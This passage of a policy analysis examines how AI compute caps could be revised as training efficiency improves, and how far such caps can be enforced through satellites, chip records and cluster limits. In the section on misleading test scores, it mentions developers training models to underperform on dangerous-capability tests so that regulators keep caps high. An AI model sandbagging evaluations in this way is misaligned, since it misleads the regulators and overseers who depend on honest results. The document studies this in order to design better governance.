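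The wording is inconsistent, because one clause has the technical body "propose" changes while others let it make them, subject to a veto. If changes stand unless vetoed, an ordinary cut would remain in force without any council action, but an urgent cut would expire after 30 days. A drafter would probably want the urgent cut to remain and the ordinary one to lapse.

Aguirre's agency would agree limits with the signatory countries, which would then give them legal force. It could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that were "safe and advisable". Keep the Future Human suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard for raising it. Nobody can provide such a guarantee for a large language model, so for now the agency could only lower the cap. The plan has no timetable or voting rule. Its table of safety standards keeps systems above the cap illegal until an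 "international agreed lift", which suggests that the agency could not raise the cap alone.

In the European Union, the Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not need a full vote of Parliament. The Commission can also declare that a single model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of models above the threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It can therefore address an unusually efficient model without changing the threshold for everyone. Under a cap, such a decision would come too late to prevent the model's training, but it could still prevent its release.

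The slowest procedure is in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system by rule, but the old one would stay in force until a joint resolution approving the change became law, which is as hard as passing a new statute. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP after seven years, and models that had it could be far below the threshold.

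Other American rules gave officials more freedom. President Biden's executive order let the Secretary of Commerce update its threshold as needed. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have given a similar power to a new state office.

| Proposal or law | Who changes the number | Approval needed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Member countries, later an agency | Not specified | At least yearly |
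| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | Executive Council; each member has a veto | At any time; general review every three years |
| Keep the Future Human | International agency | Agreement with signatories | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No full vote of Parliament | When the Commission chooses |
| S. 2938 | Energy Secretary proposes | New law | When the Secretary chooses |

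In all five, the existing cap stays in force if nobody acts. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models with the same compute, so a deadlock has the same effect as loosening the cap.

### Choosing the new number from capability tests

Most of these clauses leave the size of a change to whoever makes it. To decide the size, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, using capability tests as a guide. They reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause, because nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of. But a broad set of tests could show how much less compute a given level of performance now takes.

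The regulator would record the score of a model whose training compute is known, then wait for a newer model to reach that score with less. The paper gives no formula for the cut, but the simplest is proportional:

new cap = old cap × (compute needed now ÷ compute needed before)

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now takes 2 × 10^24:

10^25 × (2 × 10^24 ÷ 10^25) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

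Without the cut, a developer could use the new method in a run of 10^25 FLOP and get a model that would previously have taken 5 × 10^25.

On the same evidence, a cap of 10^26 would fall to 2 × 10^25. This assumes that the new method saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, which experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt. If the method saves a larger proportion in large runs, a cap based on tests of small models will be too high.

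The method also reacts only after somebody has found the improvement. By the time the regulator has tested the lower-compute model, its developer may already be using the same technique in a run at the full cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for a "substantial safety margin", mainly because tests are imprecise, but do not specify which tests to use.

### How test scores can mislead

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions like those in the test. Suppose the developer in the example did this, and on fresh questions the model is only as good as an older one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Efficiency has then risen 2.5-fold, not fivefold, and the cap should fall to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who trusted the original score would set the cap at half that and ban models that the law was meant to allow.

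Companies subject to a cap would more often have the opposite incentive. A high score for a model trained with little compute leads to a lower cap, so a developer would want its models to look inefficient when the regulator tests them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that developers might train models to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a company made a fivefold efficiency gain look like a 1.25-fold gain, the cap would fall only to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company could then train a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods, four times what the law intended.

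Even an honestly run test is noisy, and small errors in the score produce large errors in the compute estimate. If models gain ten points on a test for each tenfold increase in training compute, an error of three points corresponds to a factor of two in compute (10^0.3 ≈ 2). If the test then implies a new cap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the correct cap could be anywhere from 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Testing many models makes this worse if a single success is enough to trigger a cut. Suppose 20 developers each submit a model that is truly three points short of the target, and each has a one-in-six chance of reaching it by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent:

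1 − (5/6)^20 ≈ 0.97

If the rule has no way to reverse a mistaken cut, these errors accumulate and the cap falls even when algorithms have not improved. A regulator could guard against mistaken cuts by retesting the model on unpublished questions and requiring a second model to confirm the result. It could also use the median across many tests, as in MIRI's study of catch-up progress, because a single unusual score barely changes the median.

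The regulator also has to hold inference compute constant, or a model that reasons for longer will look like one that took less compute to train. Scher and colleagues point out that a new prompting method could make an old model much better at some critical task. Lowering the cap on new training would not affect that model, which has already been trained.

### What a delay costs

A cap that was right at the last review is too high by a factor of g^t after t years without a change.

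| Time since the cap was right | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 |
| 3 years | 27 | 1,000 |

Just before a yearly review, a cap of 10^25 FLOP therefore permits capabilities that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier if g is 3, or 10^26 FLOP if g is 10. On average over the year, the cap is too high by a factor of about 1.8 if g is 3 and 3.9 if g is 10.

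Real reviews would be slower than this because evidence takes time to collect and laws take time to change. Suppose experts finish their measurements three months before each yearly conference, and governments then need six months to put the new cap into force. Just before its replacement takes effect, each cap would be based on evidence 21 months old, and would be too high by a factor of 6.8 if g is 3, or 56 if g is 10.

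A regulator can compensate by cutting the cap further than the evidence requires. If g is 3 and reviews are yearly, a cap set at a third of the intended level never becomes too high between reviews. But it is too strict for nearly the whole year, and the regulator must guess next year's g to choose the margin.

A regulator with the legal authority to act quickly may still not do so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal European Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026. By April, the threshold was unchanged and reflected technology from two and a half years earlier, as Bertuzzi noted. At a g of 3, efficiency changes 16-fold in that time. The threshold began to matter more in August, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market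 and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Congress can let American agencies update the cap faster by authorising interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests this for compute thresholds, because slow updates have made the legal definitions of other new technologies useless or even harmful. But affected companies could then point out a mistake only after the rule had bound them.

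### A schedule, a trigger or a yearly meeting

A law could lower the cap automatically each month, without waiting for a review, and let a regulator correct the rate once a year. If the schedule assumes a g of 3 and the true figure is 10, the cap ends the year at 3.3 times the intended level, compared with 10 times for an unchanged cap. If the true figure is 2, the cap ends the year too low by a factor of 1.5, while an unchanged cap would be too high by a factor of 2. In proportional terms, this schedule comes closer to the intended level than an unchanged cap whenever the true g is above about 1.7.

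Another option is to change the cap whenever somebody discovers a large improvement. This suits sudden jumps, such as the Transformer's estimated 7.2-fold saving in compute. The table compares how far the cap can rise above its intended level under the three procedures, assuming that the regulator notices an improvement once it reaches a factor of two and then takes 30 days to respond. The last column shows the case where a 7.2-fold gain arrives just after a review and nothing else improves.

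| Procedure | Largest error at g = 3 | Largest error at g = 10 | After a sudden 7.2-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | 3 | 10 | 7.2 for a year |
| Threefold yearly schedule, corrected once a year | None | 3.3 | 7.2, falling to 2.4 by the end of the year |
| Review on discovery | 2.2 | 2.4 | 7.2 for 30 days |

On these assumptions, review on discovery looks best unless the schedule happens to match g. But like the expert votes in davidad's plan, it may miss secret methods and gradual gains. Important inventions may also look modest at first, as the Transformer would have in tests on the small models of 2017.

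Yearly meetings are the slowest of the three options, but a fixed schedule makes reviews less likely to be skipped. A survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. Every agency surveyed said such reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time, though the best interval is unknown.

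Combining the procedures can also make up for gaps in each. A schedule keeps lowering the cap if a meeting ends in deadlock, and an emergency power allows a response to jumps that the schedule did not account for. Davidad's plan uses a similar combination, but the cap would keep rising if his experts deadlocked.

### Pressure on the regulator

Most of the organised pressure on a regulator would probably be to raise the cap. A company at the limit knows which model it cannot build and can afford to lobby for a higher cap, while the people the cap protects may never realise that it protected them.

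Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were about to cross the threshold in the EU's AI Act. That is a good reason to raise the threshold for a reporting rule, so that regulators can concentrate on the leading models. Under a cap, it would mean that many more developers can now afford the training runs that the law forbids. A regulator that raised the cap to keep the number of affected companies small would abandon the aim of limiting capability.

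The regulator would also depend on companies for evidence that they would be worse off reporting. Suppose one company has a secret method that is five times as efficient as its rivals' methods. If it reports the method and the regulator cuts the cap to a fifth, the company keeps its lead over its rivals, but its next model will be much weaker than if it had stayed silent.

How much a regulator could discover for itself depends on which developers must share information. S. 2938 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP were equally capable, it would be the best evidence that the threshold was out of date, but the bill would give the Energy Department no right to its code. Aguirre would have chip owners report the total computation on their hardware, which would not show what they gained from it. MIRI's draft goes furthest, giving inspectors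 the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could spot new methods well below the cap. A company could still keep a method secret by testing it only in smaller runs.

Developers can reasonably expect to know the rules before they book chips and prepare data for a large run. A published schedule meets that expectation better than yearly negotiations do, but an emergency cut gives no warning. Letting runs finish under the cap that applied when they began protects developers from ordinary cuts, but it would defeat the purpose of an emergency cut. A 145-day run that began the day before the cut could continue for almost five months with the method that prompted it. A drafter could instead require the run to stop and provide compensation for the developer's lost chip time.

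### Fewer votes to lower than to raise

Scher and colleagues defend their consensus rule by arguing that it resists short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. The rule makes the thresholds equally hard to lower, except during the first 30 days of an emergency. If a new method made training 7.2 times as efficient, the Director-General could lower the cap from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. After 30 days, either country could restore the old cap by withholding its approval, even if tests had confirmed the danger.

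A treaty could make lowering the cap easier than raising it, since the council can reverse an unnecessary cut at its next meeting but cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied its parameters. In a council of five, for example, lowering the cap might require three votes and raising it four. If a cut passed by three votes to two, its opponents would have to win over two of the three supporters to undo it.

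The objection to letting a narrow majority lower the cap is that countries without leading AI companies might do so to hold back those that have them, or to stop AI development altogether. A country that kept losing such votes might leave the treaty. MIRI's draft permits withdrawal with 12 months' notice, though the country would have to give up its large chip clusters. Limiting the size of each cut, or having cuts expire unless a larger majority renewed them, would reduce the danger of abuse.

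A council with only two members cannot use such compromises, because either both must agree to a cut or each can impose one on the other. MIRI's proposal avoids this by having both governments choose a Director-General, who makes the emergency cut. A stronger version would keep the cut in force until both governments voted to reverse it. Each government would then have to accept that the other could prolong a mistaken cut for as long as it found the cut useful.

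Aguirre makes the cap harder to raise by requiring stronger evidence rather than stricter voting rules. This avoids disputes over how many votes each country has, but somebody must still decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### What earlier treaties offer

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 also set a numerical cap, limiting American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Because that cap applied to the size of the explosion itself, better bomb design did not change what it allowed. A cap in FLOP limits only an input to training, so the models it allows can become more capable as algorithms improve.

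Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for faster revision. Its Article XV allows administrative and technical changes through an easier procedure than full amendments, and they suggest that an AI agreement could use similar wording. A new cap probably would not count as a technical change. Although the cap is only a number in a definition, it determines which models anyone may build, and a government that opposed a lower cap would insist that the change was substantive.

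The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure designed for this kind of change. Its members can adopt an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The adjustment then binds every member, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

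The procedure worked quickly by the standards of treaties. The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992, the members had agreed to end nearly all of that use in those countries by 1996. An AI treaty could likewise use adjustments to change the FLOP cap and amendments to add anything new, such as a limit on inference.

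The comparison fails in several places. The damage from a tonne of CFCs depends on chemistry, and scientists anywhere can measure the ozone layer, while the effect of a FLOP depends on methods that companies keep secret. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the products they gave up, but the nearest substitute for training compute is a better algorithm, which defeats the purpose of the cap.

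Adjustments normally take effect six months after members receive formal notice. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but if g is 10, six months is enough to make an AI cap three times too high. The voting rule may be the hardest part to copy. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and neither country is likely to join a treaty that lets others outvote it on how large a model its companies may train.

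## How low a cap can go and still be enforced

A regulator can lower a cap as far as it likes on paper, but the new number matters only if someone can catch the developers who ignore it. Every cut makes this harder, because a smaller cluster of chips is then enough for an illegal run. A developer that wants to avoid attention can also train slowly. If each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the smallest cluster that could reach the cap within a year is

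number of H100s = cap ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7)

where the last figure is the number of seconds in a year. The power column below assumes a round one kilowatt per chip.

| Cap | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 80 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 8 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.08 MW |

### Which part of enforcement fails first

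In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide enforcement into monitoring declared sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding undeclared sites. They conclude that finding undeclared sites becomes impossible first as the cap falls.

The size of the cap has little effect on how hard it is to monitor declared sites, because inspectors, cameras and power meters can check every chip in a building. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power. The main problem is the cost of monitoring so many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW, roughly the size that would need monitoring under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. MIRI's draft agreement would reduce the number of sites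 by moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into larger monitored buildings, where the owners could keep using their chips remotely.

New chips are also fairly easy to track, because they come from very few factories. For example, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. A secret factory for advanced chips is not feasible today. It would become more feasible if the cap were low enough to break with simpler chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

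### Finding a data centre from outside

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The best clue is the cooling equipment, because a 10 MW site needs large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, which is unusual on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

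The evidence for the 10 MW limit is weak because it comes from a single open-source classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues at MIRI independently put the limit for intelligence agencies at around the same size, though they say only that detection at that size is "probably possible".

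A site just below the limit can do a great deal of training:

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year

It would exceed a cap of 10^25 in 29 days and a cap of 10^24 in less than three, so satellite monitoring alone could not enforce either. Satellite monitoring would be barely enough to enforce a cap slightly above 10^26 and would have a comfortable margin at 10^27, provided that nobody was trying to hide.

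Deliberate concealment removes most of that margin. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than the highest proposed cap.

Electricity records help narrow the search because AI chips draw power steadily day and night, but smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines do too. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government running a secret project would be unlikely to allow.

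As chips become more efficient, the lowest cap that satellites can police rises, while the regulator is trying to lower the actual cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, lists about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the site today and projects about 2,290 in 2028. At the higher density, a 10 MW site could perform 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

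### What chip records can add

Below 10^26, enforcement has to rely mainly on declarations and on records of who bought which chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have already used public records to match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect more work to account for much of the rest and leave about a million chips unexplained. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

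That bound is far too loose to enforce any proposed cap, since a million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. The figures are also uncertain. They appear to count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the estimates come largely from chip makers' revenue, analysts' reports and company statements, not from tracking individual chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction for about a million H100-equivalents that had been counted under both Oracle and "Other". That error was as large as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten hope to reach.

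Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and researchers have located sites holding only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million. The catalogue has grown since, and Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. But those sites average more than 150 MW, so finding them is little evidence that anyone could find a 1 MW site. Epoch AI warned in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

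Smuggling can make sales records unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of US export controls, with a median of 660,000. If Chinese authorities found and declared 99 percent of the median figure, the remaining 6,600 could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, eight times a cap of 10^25. The US government would have the same trouble proving to China that it had declared all of its own chips.

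Governments can do much better than outside researchers. They can make owners register their chips, demand several years of sales records from manufacturers and server companies, and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, foreign inspectors would check samples of those records, and governments would offer to buy chips from owners who came forward. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), note that whistleblowers and chain-of-custody checks could work even if a developer split its training among fairly small clusters. But a small site employs fewer people, so fewer potential whistleblowers know about it.

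The records are easiest to build before more chips leave the factories. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten counted.

### MIRI's 16-chip limit

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Owners of anything larger would have to declare it and put it in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or have fast enough connections between them. A separate limit on total memory is meant to make it harder to train one model across many small clusters.

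Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. It is also meant to make an illegal run too slow to be practical. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the run would take almost five years. A drafter should still plan for 730 days, because someone breaking the law would have a strong incentive to use 8-bit arithmetic.

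The limit gives much less protection against illegal post-training. The draft forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models, and 16 H100s could perform that much in 73 days at MIRI's speed or six months at the lower speed. An owner could therefore train a strong open-weight model beyond what the draft allows, using a cluster that inspectors had no right to see.

Better algorithms would weaken the main limit too. If g is 3, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10^23 in two years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in about 200 days, even at the lower speed. To keep the original protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years, when it would apply to ordinary workstations.

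MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues describe finding 100,000 chips as easy and 10,000 as probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable therefore starts with the largest clusters. Authorities would register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would need two years for the rest. The agreement's text conflicts with this timetable, because it gives each country only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

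Missing a cluster of 20 or 30 chips would not do much harm under a cap of 10^24, since the cluster would need at least a year to reach the cap. Missing a cluster of 100 would be more serious, because it would reach the cap in 117 days at MIRI's speed or 290 days at the lower one. MIRI expects detection to become difficult at about 100 chips, so a cap of 10^24 is at the edge of what MIRI thinks inspectors could enforce, even before any further cuts to the cap.

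### How long a falling cap remains enforceable

A cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls by a factor of g each year reaches a lower level after

years = log(10^27 ÷ lower level) ÷ log(g)

The table gives the time until the cap passes the level that satellites alone could police, and then the two levels used in the lower proposals.

| g | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
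| 3 | 1.9 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| 16 | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

At the historical rate of about threefold a year, a government would have a little over six years before enforcement had to find clusters of about 80 chips instead of 80,000. At tenfold a year, it would have three years. A cap that started at 10^26 would fall to 10^24 in 4.2 years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. These times assume that chips don't improve. If the chips that secret sites could obtain became 1.6 times as efficient each year, a cap falling threefold a year would pass the satellite limit after about 16 months instead of 23.

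Harack and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Starting from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they find that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special verification hardware. That would make declared sites much easier to monitor. But if g is near 10, the cap would fall from 10^27 to 10^24 in about the same time, so governments would have to start building the hardware well before they needed it.

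### Tracking chips from the factory

The most direct reply is to stop hidden sites from getting new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, governments need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. Hidden sites would also be left with older, less efficient chips, which would gradually wear out.

This works well for a fixed cap, but a declining cap can drop faster than chips wear out. Suppose inspectors miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s when a cap of 10^26 FLOP takes effect. The cluster can perform only 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, too little to threaten the cap. If half the chips fail within three years, the other 500 can still perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP a year. But at a g of 3, the cap will have fallen to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster can now exceed it. The first search therefore has to be thorough enough to find clusters that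 could exceed the lowest cap the regulator ever expects to set, or governments must keep searching.

Tracking also needs the cooperation of every country that makes AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect this to be feasible because the supply chain is narrow, though they concede that China is developing its own. Their draft would halt production wherever tracking proves impossible. In the United States, the Chip Security Act, which aims to verify the location of exported chips, was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill in July 2026, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. An arms-control agreement would also have to cover chips that are not exported.

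### Slowing the fall

Governments can also make the cap fall more slowly by restricting research into more efficient algorithms. If they reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a cap would take 17 years to fall from 10^27 to 10^24 instead of 6.3. If they reduced it to 1.1, the fall would take 72 years. Better detection gains much less time. If investigators learned to find clusters a tenth the size of the smallest they can find now, a cap falling threefold a year would stay enforceable for only 2.1 years longer.

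On these numbers, a research limit that works even moderately well helps enforcement more than a large advance in satellite surveillance would. But inspectors would then have to monitor research as well as buildings. MIRI's limits on chip design would also help inspectors directly, because more efficient chips let a hidden data centre do the same work with less electricity.

### A floor under the cap

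A regulator could instead announce a level below which the cap will not fall. It would estimate the smallest cluster that inspectors could reliably find and the longest run that a violator might attempt, then multiply:

floor = number of chips × useful speed × time

For training runs of up to a year, the lowest enforceable cap would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP if inspectors could find only clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, 1.3 × 10^25 if they could find clusters of 1,000, and 1.3 × 10^24 if they could find clusters of 100. Inspectors could enforce the highest of these caps mainly with satellites, as long as violators made little effort to hide. The middle cap would require nearly complete chip records, and the lowest would require inspectors to find clusters that MIRI considers hard to find.

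Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need. An article in War on the Rocks describes each side's number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than a technical finding. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections. Setting a floor under a compute cap would likewise mean banning what governments can check and leaving the rest for later.

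A cap high enough to enforce would keep the law from burdening only the people who obey it. If a cap falls to 10^23 FLOP and nobody can find the clusters used to break it, universities and ordinary companies will give up their training runs while secret projects continue. The inspections needed to prevent this would have to cover offices, laboratories and eventually homes.

Permitted capability starts to grow again as soon as the cap reaches its floor and stops falling. If g is 3, developers at the floor could use ten times as much effective compute after 2.1 years. A floor therefore only postpones the problem unless governments use the time to restrict research, control how people use the strongest models or build better defences.

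How much cheating a regulator can tolerate depends on the harm it fears. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, and note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite its success, did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. For them, a cap that a few secret projects can evade has failed. But a cap that most developers obey would still do some good against harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud. A regulator worried mainly about those harms could keep lowering the cap for declared sites even after it could no longer find every hidden one. Each further cut, however, would increase the advantage of cheating and give rival governments more reason to suspect each other of it.
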